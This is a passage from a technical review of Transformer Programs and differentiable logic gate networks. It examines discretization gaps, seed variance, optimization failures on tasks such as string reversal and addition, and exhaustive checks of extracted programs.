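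Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that the problem can persist even when every choice is nearly certain. The proof concerns logic gate networks, but its construction is simple enough to follow without them.

Suppose the correct output is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the network can't distinguish the cases. The best constant prediction under squared error is 0.64. The network adds up the outputs of 100 gates and multiplies the sum by 0.64. Each gate has a 99% weight on "always 0" and a 1% weight on "always 1", so its soft output is 0.01. The outputs sum to 1, so the network predicts exactly 0.64.

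Extraction turns all 100 gates into "always 0". The prediction drops to 0, and the average squared error rises by 0.64², or 0.4096. Setting one gate to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would have kept the prediction at 0.64. With more gates, each choice can be even more certain, but the error added by rounding stays the same.

Gerlach's soft network uses weights without noise. If training instead sampled a definite option for each gate, the sum would vary around 1, and the average error would be about 0.4055 above the optimum. This extra error would push training away from this solution. Soft samples at high temperatures vary much less, so the push would be weaker. A similar problem could affect Transformer Programs, because their classifier also sums contributions from many variables.

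### Addition: 90% before extraction, 14% after

Lee and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of one or two digits. It had four layers, each with 24 heads and 8 MLPs. They evaluated it during and after a run of 500 epochs:

| Model | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|
| Soft model at epoch 71 | 90.50% |
| Program extracted at epoch 71 | 14.16% |
| Finished run at epoch 500 | 56.12% |

The scoring rules differ slightly, but this can't explain the drop at epoch 71, because the soft model is scored more strictly. It must produce the right filler symbols in unused answer positions as well as the right digits, whereas the program's score ignores the filler. Counting an answer as correct only when every digit is right makes the drop look larger. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would fall from about 97% to 52%.

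Lee and colleagues don't give the temperature at epoch 71, but it can be calculated from their default schedule, stretched over 500 epochs:

```
τ(71) = 3.0 × (0.01 / 3.0)^(71 / 500) ≈ 1.33
```

At this temperature, the model still blends its options. Attention shows this most clearly, because a match can't score above 1. An addition input has at most six positions: a start marker, a plus sign and four digits. Under the published attention formula, without noise or the distance factor, a single match among six positions gets a weight of about 0.30, and the other five get 0.14 each. The match's weight doesn't reach 0.90 until about epoch 213.

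If the implementation follows that formula, the soft model that answered 90.50% of the problems correctly used averages over several positions. Extraction replaced each average with a single value, so later layers received inputs unlike those they had trained on.

Further training recovered some of the lost accuracy, as the network learned to work with sharper choices while the temperature fell. The discrete program from the finished run scored 42 points higher than the one extracted at epoch 71, but 34 points lower than the soft model at that epoch.

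Stopping at the best soft score is therefore a poor strategy. Comparing the peak soft scores of different runs doesn't reliably identify the best program either. Among the addition runs that included this one, the best final score was 69.60%, but a different seed had the highest soft peak.

### Double histogram: similar peaks, different endings

The double histogram task shows how little a soft peak can reveal. Lee and colleagues trained five models for 300 epochs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Each had four layers with 16 heads and 8 MLPs per layer, and each soft model exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy at some point in training:

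| Seed | Final program | Drop from the soft peak |
|---|---|---|
| 13877 | 32.01% | More than 67 points |
| 27983 | 92.10% | More than 7 points |
| 47389 | 77.28% | More than 22 points |
| 51229 | 96.90% | More than 2 points |
| 56543 | 100.00% | None |

The peaks differ by less than 0.11 points, but the final scores differ by 68. The architecture can't have caused the four lower scores, since the fifth model had the same components and reached 100% on the test set.

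Lee and colleagues suggest that lowering the temperature changes the information passed to later components, which may then work less well. This explanation fits the curves, but they didn't test it against others, such as the erratic gradients at low temperatures. Holding the temperature fixed at several points during training could distinguish between the two. If accuracy recovered, the components had probably needed more time to adapt.

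### Dividing the loss into gaps

The discretization gap compares a trained soft model with the hard model made from it. It doesn't measure how far the hard model is from the best program available. Gerlach makes this distinction by defining three gaps, where *R* is the average loss:

```
training gap       = R(trained soft model) − R(best soft model)
relaxation gap     = R(best soft model)    − R(best discrete model)
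discretization gap = R(hard model)         − R(trained soft model)
```

The training, relaxation and discretization gaps add up to the hard model's loss minus the best discrete model's loss. The training gap is always at least zero. The relaxation gap is zero or negative because the soft models include every discrete model. The discretization gap can have either sign, since rounding sometimes lowers the loss.

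Lee and colleagues' addition model gives a rough illustration of these gaps, measured in accuracy instead of loss. If a perfect addition program exists in their architecture, the relaxation gap is zero, and the training gap at epoch 71 is the 9.5 points by which the soft model falls short of a perfect score. Extraction lowers accuracy by another 76 points.

By epoch 500, the temperature has fallen to 0.01. If the soft and hard models now agree, the discretization gap is zero and the missing 44 points all come from the training gap. Annealing has therefore reduced the discretization gap partly by making the soft model worse. A small discretization gap at the end of training doesn't show that the program is good.

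*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) divides the discretization gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of options with the top one. The computation gap comes from how the chosen option handles its inputs. In a logic gate network, for example, a soft AND gate multiplies its inputs, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.42, whereas a real AND gate accepts only 0s and 1s. With binary inputs the soft and real gates agree, so the computation gap disappears.

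The algorithmic tasks for Transformer Programs use one-hot tokens and positions as input. Once every gate, matching rule, attention pattern and MLP output is discrete, all later categorical variables are also one-hot, and the counts are integers. The discretization gap on these tasks should therefore be entirely selection gap.

### Noise or hard choices

Much of the evidence on how to reduce this gap comes from logic gate networks. Yousefi and colleagues used Gumbel noise with the straight-through estimator, so the forward pass made hard choices. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the discretization gap by 98% compared with a plain softmax. The gap stayed small in networks of 6 to 12 layers but grew with depth when a plain softmax was used.

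The share of "unused gates" also fell, from 49.81% to zero. These are neurons whose probabilities are still about as spread out as before training. Converting such a neuron into a single gate discards most of the mixture that the rest of the network had learned to use.

Since this method combines noise with hard choices, either could be responsible for the improvement. Kim tested all four combinations on six-layer networks that classify black-and-white images of handwritten digits. These are the selection gaps at τ = 2, in percentage points:

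| Forward pass | Gumbel noise | Largest gap during training | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | No | 24 | 0.6 |
| Soft mixture | Yes | 40 | 2.1 |
| Hard choice | No | 0 | 0 |
| Hard choice | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Hard choices removed nearly all of the gap, while adding noise to a soft mixture made it larger. Kim's explanation is that a soft network can lower its loss by blending options even if none of them works well alone. When the forward pass uses only one option, the loss is low only if that option works by itself.

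The trained gates support this explanation. At τ = 1, 84–93% of the gates in each layer had a top probability above 0.9 with hard choices and no noise, but only 45–66% did with soft mixtures and noise. Soft mixtures without noise reached 75–96%, so noise seems to keep soft gates from concentrating their probability on one option.

Both studies found smaller gaps when noise was combined with hard choices, but their results differ for noise in soft networks. When Yousefi and colleagues kept the noise but removed the hard choices, the gap was still smaller than with a plain softmax. Their networks were twice as deep and classified colour photographs, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

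Making hard choices with added noise can fail at low temperatures (τ). In Kim's digit experiments, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50% at τ = 0.05. At low τ, the gradient concentrates on the gate selected with that noise, so training can reinforce a poor choice. Yousefi and colleagues saw no comparable drop on CIFAR-10, where final accuracy was 54.6% at τ = 0.01 and 57.5% at τ = 1.

Kim's remedy, CAGE, lowers the temperature of the backward pass from about 3 towards 0.5 as the gates get closer to selecting a single option, measured by their average top probability. This kept accuracy near 98% on the digits. The benefit was less clear in Gerlach's tests on CIFAR-10. On a small network, CAGE scored 63.3%, compared with 64.6% for soft training followed by rounding. On a larger network, CAGE scored 68.2% and soft training with rounding scored 67.7%.

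*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead traces both discretization errors and vanishing gradients to the way each neuron stores its choice of gate, and proposes a more compact representation.

### Testing the smoothing lemma

Yousefi and colleagues explain the benefit of noise with the curvature formula mentioned earlier, whose error term grows faster than its curvature penalty as the temperature falls. They state it as a lemma for scores *z*, Gumbel noise *g* and a loss *L*:

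```
E[ L(softmax((z + g)/τ)) ]
    = L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π² / 12τ²) tr(H) + O(τ⁻³)
```

Here tr(H) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the scaled scores *z*/τ. The proof expands the loss to second order, assuming *g*/τ is small. The Gumbel noise *g* has a nonzero mean, but adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so the mean drops out. The curvature term comes from the variance of *g*, which is π²/6.

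This term gets larger as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.1, which Yousefi and colleagues give as an example of strong smoothing, *g*/τ has a standard deviation of about 12.8, so it is not a small disturbance.

A case with two options shows the size of the error. Suppose the right option's score is 1 higher than the wrong one's, and the loss is the weight on the wrong option. The average loss can be calculated directly and compared with the lemma's prediction without its remainder:

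| τ | Loss without noise | Actual average with noise | Lemma's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.418 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.270 | 0.0075 |

At τ = 3, the predicted effect of the noise is close to the real one. At τ = 1, the temperature used in the main experiments, it is about twice the real effect. At τ = 0.1, it is about 1/36 of the real effect.

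Another limitation is that the lemma describes a loss computed from soft samples, whereas the straight-through method computes the loss from hard choices. The curvature measurements are also inconclusive, because the estimated totals were negative, and a negative total that falls further can mean stronger downward curvature instead of a flatter surface. Kim's explanation, that training with hard choices matches how the final network works, needs no assumption about curvature.

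### What carries over to Transformer Programs

Transformer Programs train with soft mixtures and Gumbel noise, the combination with the largest gaps in Kim's experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Kim held the temperature fixed, while Transformer Programs lower it to 0.01. A fixed temperature of τ = 0.05 reduced the final gap in Kim's networks with soft mixtures and noise to 0.7 points, but it also reduced their accuracy to about 85%.

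Yousefi and colleagues put the usual loss in logic gate networks at about 3%, far below the 76 points the Transformer Program lost in the addition example. That example comes from the middle of training, when gaps tend to be largest. A logic gate network also adds up the outputs of thousands of gates, so individual errors can cancel, while one wrong read gate in a Transformer Program can spoil a whole head.

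Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report using hard choices in the forward pass of a Transformer Program, though this is the obvious experiment. For attention, an argmax with soft gradients would be safer than sampling, because unscaled Gumbel noise would often select the wrong position.

Using separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes might also help. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature in the forward pass to keep choices nearly discrete, and a high one in the backward pass to spread the gradient over more options. In logic gate networks, this led to more even use of the 16 gates. The standard Transformer Program schedule uses one temperature for both passes.

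One can also fix some choices before training ends, so that the remaining parts can adapt to them. In Gerlach's small CIFAR-10 network, fixing all gates partway through training gave 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for rounding only at the end. No schedule for fixing gates was best in every network.

Gerlach also tested ways to predict which gates are safe to fix. How decided a gate was proved a weak predictor, with a rank correlation with the actual change in loss of between 0.02 and 0.45, depending on the network and layer. Multiplying the gradient at a gate's output by the change that rounding would cause there gave a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

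The same calculation could be done for read gates and predicate rows. But it is accurate only for small changes, and at τ = 1.33 rounding a head's attention changes its output a lot. It would therefore be most useful late in the schedule, after the soft model has already lost some accuracy.

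## Why training misses programs that exist

A Transformer Program can also fail because the soft model never solved the task. Either the architecture can't express a correct program, or it can but gradient descent doesn't find one. The first problem requires different components, but in the second case extra components may only enlarge the search space.

When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary and maximum length of their tasks from 8 to 16, Transformer Programs fell more than 50 points behind ordinary transformers in the hardest setting. They conclude that the main problem is optimization, because for many of the tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to learn. Hard attention is also less expressive than ordinary attention, which could account for part of the gap.

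Writing a program by hand is a standard way to prove that an architecture can express a solution. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) does this for ordinary transformers, using a compiler that turns handwritten programs into weights. It shows that transformers can represent addition and parity (whether a count is odd or even) for inputs of any length.

### A short program for reversal

String reversal is the best-studied example. Sochirca and colleagues used the model size that worked best on short strings, three layers of eight heads. It got 99.7% of tokens right at the original task size but only 42% when the vocabulary and maximum length were both 16. Accuracy on the training examples also fell, so overfitting can't be the main cause. In other runs, increasing the dataset from 20,000 to 100,000 examples raised accuracy only from 47% to 51%.

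Yet two layers with one head each are enough. Friedman and colleagues adapted this program from the RASP solution:

```
length = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, key == END), positions)
target = length - positions
output = aggregate(select(positions, target, ==), tokens)
```

The first head looks for the end marker and copies its position. An MLP subtracts the current position from that number. The second head goes to the position with the resulting number and copies the token there. For "abbc", with a start marker at position 0 and an end marker at position 5, the steps are:

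| Position | Token | First head writes | MLP writes | Second head copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 5 | 5 | end |
| 1 | a | 5 | 4 | c |
| 2 | b | 5 | 3 | b |
| 3 | b | 5 | 2 | b |
| 4 | c | 5 | 1 | a |
| 5 | end | 5 | 0 | start |

Positions 1 to 4 now hold "cbba". The larger model can express this program too, because its classifier can give every unused component a weight of zero.

### Setting parts of the program by hand

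To find out which part training misses, Friedman and colleagues initialized some parts of a two-layer model to the values this program needs, then trained it for 100 epochs. The vocabulary size and maximum length were both 16. They could set the variables that each head and the MLP read, and the matching rules of the two heads. The MLP's internal weights and the classifier always started at random, so every run had to learn the subtraction. Training may have changed the hand-set values.

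These are the token accuracies of the resulting programs, in percent:

| Parts that started at random | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Variables read by the first head | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| Matching rule of the first head | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Variables read by the MLP | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Variables read by the second head | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
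| Matching rule of the second head | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |

The architecture can express a nearly perfect program at this size, and training can complete one if it starts close enough, though not reliably. One of the three runs with every variable and rule in place still got about a fifth of the tokens wrong.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one component of either attention layer starts at random, but that it can recover the MLP's inputs. Their results support this for three of the four attention components, but not for the first head's matching rule. When that rule started at random, one seed reached 99.1% and the average was 87%, compared with an average of 94% when nothing was random. Three seeds per setting are too few to tell those averages apart, especially as both settings include a run near 80%.

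The failures involving read gates are striking because there were so few settings to search. If the model contains only the parts in the program, the first head chooses between two variables for each of its query, key and value, which gives eight settings, two of which work. The key must be the token and the value must be the position, but the query can be either, because every query value matches the end marker. The second head chooses among four variables, which gives 64 settings. Two of these work, since swapping the query and key leaves the reversal unchanged.

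The first head has only eight possible settings, and a person could try them all in at most two hours, since models for these tasks took Friedman and colleagues five to fifteen minutes each to train. Gradient descent missed the right ones in all three runs, so the size of the search can't be the explanation here. Size would matter if the matching rules were also unknown, since each has 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible versions.

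### How a partial solution can block the full one

Friedman and colleagues suggest that attention layers may be more likely to get stuck in local minima, where every small change increases the loss even though a better solution exists further away. They did not test how this happens, so the explanation below is an interpretation of their results.

Like the two heads of the in-context program, the parts of the reversal program are useful only together. The first head supplies the length to the MLP, which supplies the target to the second head. Supplying the length doesn't lower the loss until the MLP and second head use it, so each part gets a clear gradient only after the others are roughly right.

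A simpler rule, in which one head copies from a fixed position for each output position (for example, from position 14 to position 1), helps immediately. It reverses strings of one length and fails on the rest. Scaling up the standard inputs that Lee and colleagues describe would give 13 ordinary token values and strings of up to 14 tokens, not counting the markers. If all lengths are equally common, the longest strings contain 14 of every 105 tokens, so a rule that reverses them gets 13% of tokens right. Chance matches in the other strings add about 7 points, for an estimated total of 20%. That is close to the 24% that the fully random models reached, but it doesn't prove that they used this rule.

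Once a head has learned such a rule, switching it to fetch the length would lose those points, with no gain until the other parts had changed too. This is consistent with the trained programs described earlier, in which most first-layer categorical heads find a position by its number and copy the token there. The time for a switch is also limited. On a 100-epoch schedule with the usual start and end temperatures, the temperature falls below 0.1 at about epoch 60, after which most draws give the discrete choices almost no gradient.

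The same reasoning suggests why the first head's matching rule was easier to learn than the second's. Each row of the first head's rule helps on its own. If "b" matches the end marker, every position that holds a "b" receives the length, and the rest of the program can produce the right answer there, whatever the other rows contain. The query, key and value all have fixed meanings, so the correct entry for a row never changes.

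The second head's query is the MLP's output, but training has not yet fixed what each output value means. The MLP could represent the target 4 by any of its 16 values, as long as the second head's rule maps that value to position 4. All 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) consistent assignments work equally well, but the MLP and the head have to converge on the same one while both are still changing. Setting the head's rule by hand removes this problem, because the MLP then only has to learn the labels that the rule uses.

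This account doesn't explain the MLP's results. When its read gates and internal weights both started at random, the MLP also had to learn two things that depend on each other, yet it reached 94–95% in every run. One possible reason is that its internal weights are continuous and can adapt to a blend of input variables while the gates sharpen. A head has no such weights, and its matching rule makes sense only for particular variables, but it receives a blend until the gates settle.

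In all three runs, the models with random reads in the second head did worse than the fully random ones, even though the rest of each model was correct. The hand-set parts may have made shortcuts harder to learn. The first head started out fetching the length instead of a token. The second head's rule matched equal numbers, so if position were both query and key, it would copy each token to its own place.

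The forum post *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer* describes a similar pattern in ordinary transformers. Models learned the intended step-by-step algorithm only inconsistently, but those that learned it kept it when the training objective changed. This evidence is informal and comes from a different architecture, but it also suggests that such an algorithm can be hard to learn even if it is stable once learned.

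### What handwritten programs cost

Reversal is an easy case to judge because its known solution is small. Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs for seven tasks and listed what each program needs. They also trained 240 models per task, with one to four layers, up to 16 heads and up to 8 MLPs per layer. In the table, *V* is the number of ordinary token values and *n* is the number of digits in each number added. The last column shows the share of complete answers that the best model for each task got right.

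| Task | Layers in the reference program | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100.00% |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 99.79% |
| Sorting | 3 | 0 | *V* | 100.00% |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 98.60% |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 95.75% |
| Addition | *n* + 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.73% |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | *V* | *V* | 16.45% |

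These layer and head counts are upper limits on what the task requires, since a smaller program may exist. A trained model with enough layers and heads may still be unable to represent the reference program, which may also need MLPs with more inputs or variables with more values than the model has.

The reversal result shows that training can reach a high score without finding the reference algorithm. The best trained program, from a model with four layers of 16 heads, turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The two-layer program avoids this mistake because it moves tokens regardless of what they are.

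For addition, carrying determines the number of layers. In 57 + 46, the units add up to 13, which gives a 3 and a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. Here they do, which makes 10, and the answer is 103. If the tens had added up to 8 or less, the carry would have stopped there. In the worst case, a carry has to pass through every column, and the reference program uses one layer for each step because heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs. Two more layers collect the digits at the start and combine the results at the end.

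Depth therefore limits this program to a fixed number of digits. Four layers are enough for two-digit numbers, but ten-digit numbers would need twelve. Circuit designers have a faster method called carry-lookahead, which merges neighbouring columns in pairs and then merges the results. If it were adapted here, the number of layers should grow with the logarithm of the number of digits. The compiler by Shaw and colleagues can express loops, which a Transformer Program lacks.

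The low score for two-digit addition is still mostly a training failure. Lee and colleagues later raised it from 2.73% to 58.48%, mainly by changing the training data. They kept the same number of layers, heads and MLPs but made the variables slightly wider. It is less certain whether four layers could reach 100%, because the reference program pads every number to the same width and writes leading zeros, while the trained models had to handle numbers of different widths.

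Expressivity is a more serious limit for frequency ranking. The reference program has only two layers, but it relies on the lookup table described earlier, whose size grows roughly as *N*^*V*. With six token values, that table takes 13 inputs (six counts, six first positions and the output position), while tables in the original design take two. A trained model would have to split the comparison across many small tables, and nobody has shown that a correct program can do this in four layers. The low score on frequency ranking may therefore reflect a limit of the architecture as well as of training.

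### Six layers for the bracket tasks

The bracket tasks offered a chance to test depth directly, because their reference programs have six layers and the trained models had at most four. Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models with 16 heads and 8 MLPs per layer and tested each on 2,000 strings. These are the percentages of strings with every label correct:

| Task | Best earlier model | Six layers, five seeds |
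|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 98.60 (four layers) | 97.55, 97.20, 90.15, 96.05, 94.95 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 (two layers) | 81.90, 91.70, 86.50, 84.40, 96.50 |

Nine of the ten runs did worse than the best shallower model. The tenth, on Dyck-2, did better by 15 strings in 2,000, which could be due to chance.

The comparison favours the shallower models, since each was the best of 240 and there were only five deeper runs per task. But both of the earlier models had the same number of heads and MLPs per layer, so a six-layer model could reproduce either one and leave its extra layers unused. The nine lower scores must therefore come from training. One likely reason is that the search is larger, because each read gate for a categorical variable in the last layer has 82 options in a six-layer model and 50 in a four-layer model.

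A perfect program may still need more depth. On one string, the best two-layer Dyck-2 program correctly labels a prefix as invalid, then labels the next prefix as the beginning of a valid string. No later bracket can repair an invalid prefix, so the program should have kept the label. A head can carry an error signal to later positions only if an earlier layer has detected the error, so an error detected in the last layer or in the classifier can't be passed on.

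## How the seed and the data decide which program is found

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce programs of very different quality. Published accuracies usually come from the best of many runs, so this variation tends not to show in them.

### The best run and the typical run

For each algorithmic task, Friedman and colleagues tried models with two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer, and two or four MLPs per layer. They trained each of these eight sizes with five seeds, for a total of 40 runs per task, and reported the test accuracy of the model with the best validation accuracy. Oosterlaar and colleagues noticed that the published histogram model has only one layer, which is outside the stated range.

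Separate test data makes the score a fair measure of the chosen program, but not of how often training finds one that good. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance of success per run | Best of 5 | Best of 40 | Best of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 91% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | above 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

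A method that works once in twenty runs will therefore usually look successful in a search of 40.

The double histogram task, which asks how many distinct tokens occur as often as a given one, shows how much this matters. Five groups reported these token accuracies for Transformer Programs without changes to the architecture:

| Report | What the figure describes | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Best of the grid: three layers, four heads, two MLPs | 98.40% |
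| Oosterlaar and colleagues | The same size, best of five seeds | 99.67% |
| Sochirca and colleagues | The same size, trained again | 64.11% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Baseline for their own method | 66.78% |
| Lee and colleagues | Best of a larger grid | 98.41% |

Sochirca and colleagues suspected that the original settings had included unreported changes. That seems unlikely, since Oosterlaar and colleagues got 99.67% at the published size, and both groups built on the published code. Sochirca and colleagues also trained this model on datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples, and all five results fell between 63% and 68%. Chance can explain the difference. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a good program, six independent runs all fail with probability 26%, while the best of five succeeds with probability 67%.

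The low scores lie close together, which suggests that these runs found similar partial solutions. A program that counts how often each token occurs and outputs the most likely answer for that count would get about 55% of tokens right on random strings of seven tokens with six possible values. A score of 65% requires only a little more information.

The dataset results also make it unlikely that Lai-Dang and colleagues got a low baseline only because they trained on 10,000 examples instead of 16,000. They also used weight decay, which may have had an effect. Their own method reached 91.81% on this task, less than the original method achieved in the three reports that selected the best run.

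Other training settings may change the odds. Menon and Beloglazov reported 99.88% for an unmodified model with a single seed, but they used a lower learning rate and stopped annealing at a temperature of 0.1. Their description of the task also differs from the original.

### A grid of 2,160 runs

Lee and colleagues ran the largest of these searches. They trained models on nine tasks: the seven original ones, addition, and addition with hints, in which a letter before each digit marks its place. For each task, they trained 48 model sizes, with 1 to 4 layers, 2 to 16 heads and 2 to 8 MLPs per layer, using the same five seeds for every size. They estimate that the 2,160 runs took 260 to 415 GPU hours.

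Their main results are again the best of each grid, but they also give the range across seeds. These are percentages of complete answers that were right:

| Task | Worst seed | Best seed | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 32.0 | 97.5 | 97.45 |
| Addition with hints | 24.0 | 39.7 | 39.66 |
| Frequency ranking | 6.7 | 19.1 | 16.45 |

On addition without hints, three of the five seeds got no complete answer right, and the selected model got 2.73%.

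Lee and colleagues chose the ranking model by token accuracy, so the selected model isn't the one with the most complete answers. Token accuracy can hide much of the variation between seeds. In a related set of ranking runs, the five seeds looked almost equally good, with token accuracies between 80.90% and 82.40%.

Reported results can also differ because the data changed. Lee and colleagues corrected two errors in the addition data from earlier work. The earlier generator stored each answer as a single token instead of separate digits, and it limited the second number to one digit. Their addition scores are therefore not comparable with those of Oosterlaar and colleagues.

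### What the learned programs look like

Friedman and colleagues point out that RASP can sort a string with two layers and one head, while their best sorting model has three layers of eight heads. To find out what the heads do, they read a smaller program with two layers of four heads, which was over 99% accurate. One of its heads is the one described earlier that tests for a 1 or a 4.

Friedman and colleagues also used a debugger to trace a pair of heads in a sorting program. The first-layer head copies a token and the second-layer head passes it on, so tokens from early in the string reach later positions and tokens from late in the string reach earlier ones. Each head's output only shifts the classifier's scores, and the answer depends on the sum of many such shifts. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading their more complex programs as collections of separate features instead of single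 algorithms.

Some rules don't suggest any strategy. Lai-Dang and colleagues print part of their 66.78% double histogram program, in which a second-layer head matches positions as follows:

| Query position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key position | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Token order doesn't matter in this task, because shuffling the string only shuffles the answers. A correct program therefore doesn't need such a table. The head may still pick up weak statistical clues, or it may have almost no effect on the answer.

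The programs for frequency ranking are the hardest to read. The two that Lee and colleagues analyzed have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including comments and blank lines but not the classifier weights. Friedman and colleagues' best ranking program has 666 lines and Lai-Dang and colleagues' baseline has 1,334, although their token accuracies differ by less than one point. The groups count lines differently, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. Lai-Dang and colleagues attribute part of the variation in length to random initialization, which can lead training to programs of different lengths that work similarly. Oosterlaar and colleagues tried to analyze their own programs and found the overall flow of information too hard to follow.

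Programs with different code can still implement the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues decompile ordinary transformers into programs and remove every part that has little effect on the output. For the task of finding a string's most frequent character, the exact translation of a one-layer model had 56 lines and that of a four-layer model had 16,201,616, but pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. They also report that the seed affects whether a model works on longer inputs, and so whether they can decompile it, but that the programs they extract from different seeds are often similar.

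The shortening step for Transformer Programs is much more conservative and keeps even heads that contribute nothing useful. Pruning by effect might show that two long programs share a short core, or that they solve the task in different ways.

### What extra heads buy

Oosterlaar and colleagues extended the original grid to the 48 sizes that Lee and colleagues later used, again with five seeds each. The table compares the token accuracy of the published size with that of the best size they found:

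| Task | Published size | Best size | Layers, heads and MLPs of the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.89% | 99.99% | 4, 16, 2 |
| Histogram | 99.99% | 100.00% | 1, 2, 2 |
| Double histogram | 99.67% | 99.99% | 2, 8, 8 |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | 1, 8, 4 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.39% | 83.14% | 4, 16, 8 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.65% | 99.94% | 3, 16, 8 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.22% | 99.64% | 4, 4, 4 |

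They conclude that more heads usually helped, while more layers made little difference except on frequency ranking. The gains are small, and part of them may come from the search, since the best of 240 runs will tend to beat the best of five even if size has no effect. On frequency ranking, retraining at the published size gave 6.7 points more than the original report, and the larger grid then added 0.75 points.

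One reason heads could help more than layers is that the classifier reads all of them directly. Sorting illustrates how much it can do with a single layer. In the standard version of the task, strings have up to six tokens with values from 0 to 4. Four numerical heads can count the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s in the whole string and write all four counts at every position. Let *C*_v be the number of tokens with value *v* or less. At output position *i*, the classifier can then use scores that satisfy

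```
score(v) − score(v − 1) = i − C_(v−1) − 0.5
```

The difference is positive as long as fewer than *i* tokens are smaller than *v*, and negative after that. The scores therefore rise up to the correct value and fall beyond it. They are also weighted sums of the counts plus a term for the position, which is the form the classifier allows. For the input 2, 0, 2, setting the score of 0 to zero gives:

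| Output position | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

This program needs one layer, whereas the handwritten sorting program of Lee and colleagues uses three. A layer of eight heads has exactly four numerical heads, so the best sorting model in the extended grid is just large enough to contain this program. A one-layer model with a perfect test score therefore isn't necessarily relying on rough heuristics, and extra heads can replace steps that a human programmer would put in later layers. The model's perfect score doesn't prove, however, that training found this solution.

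Extra heads may also give training more chances to find a useful feature. If each head has an independent 10% chance of learning it, at least one of four heads learns it 34% of the time, and at least one of sixteen learns it 81% of the time. But the program becomes longer, and more of its heads do little. Sorting doesn't always need that many heads, since Friedman and colleagues reached 99.99% with only two categorical heads in each of three layers.

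### Perfect scores on faulty programs

More than one program can get a perfect test score. Lee and colleagues trained a histogram model with four layers, two heads and two MLPs per layer that answered every test example correctly. But when the input is seven copies of 4, its program returns six at every position instead of seven.

The attention head counts correctly, but the program cannot output 7. It takes its possible answers from the header of the classifier's weight file, which lists only the labels 1 to 6 because no training example had the answer 7.

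Random sampling can explain this omission. With six token values and strings of one to seven tokens, there are 335,922 possible inputs, and only six contain a token seven times. A uniform sample of 16,000 inputs would miss all six about 75% of the time. A uniform test set of 2,000 would include at least one of them only 3.5% of the time, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

Lee and colleagues then ran a model of the same size, but with another seed, on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42 of them: the six with a count of seven, and 36 of the 216 in which the highest count is six. This model had a label for six, so a missing label can't explain those 36 errors. Each token value accounts for exactly 36 of the 216 inputs, so the program may have mishandled six occurrences of just one value.

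A program that fails on 42 inputs would still pass a test of 2,000 uniformly random inputs about 78% of the time. A perfect score on such a test shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.15%, or about 500 failures here.

The differences between seeds are clearer in sorting, because Lee and colleagues checked five models on all 19,530 possible inputs. With ordinary training data, none of the models was fully correct; they failed on 13, 9, 4, 9 and 20 inputs. Their error rates were all about 0.1% or lower, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a test of 2,000 inputs. One sorting program from the grid turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. The 1 wasn't in the input and could come from a classifier that favors small values near the start.

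The time needed for an exhaustive check grows quickly with input length. For the best double histogram program, the Z3 solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on strings of six tokens, and didn't finish within eight hours on strings of seven. Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python code on all 279,936 strings of seven tokens and found no errors. The check didn't cover the roughly 1.7 million possible strings of eight tokens, although the training data included strings of that length.

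### Adding the missing cases

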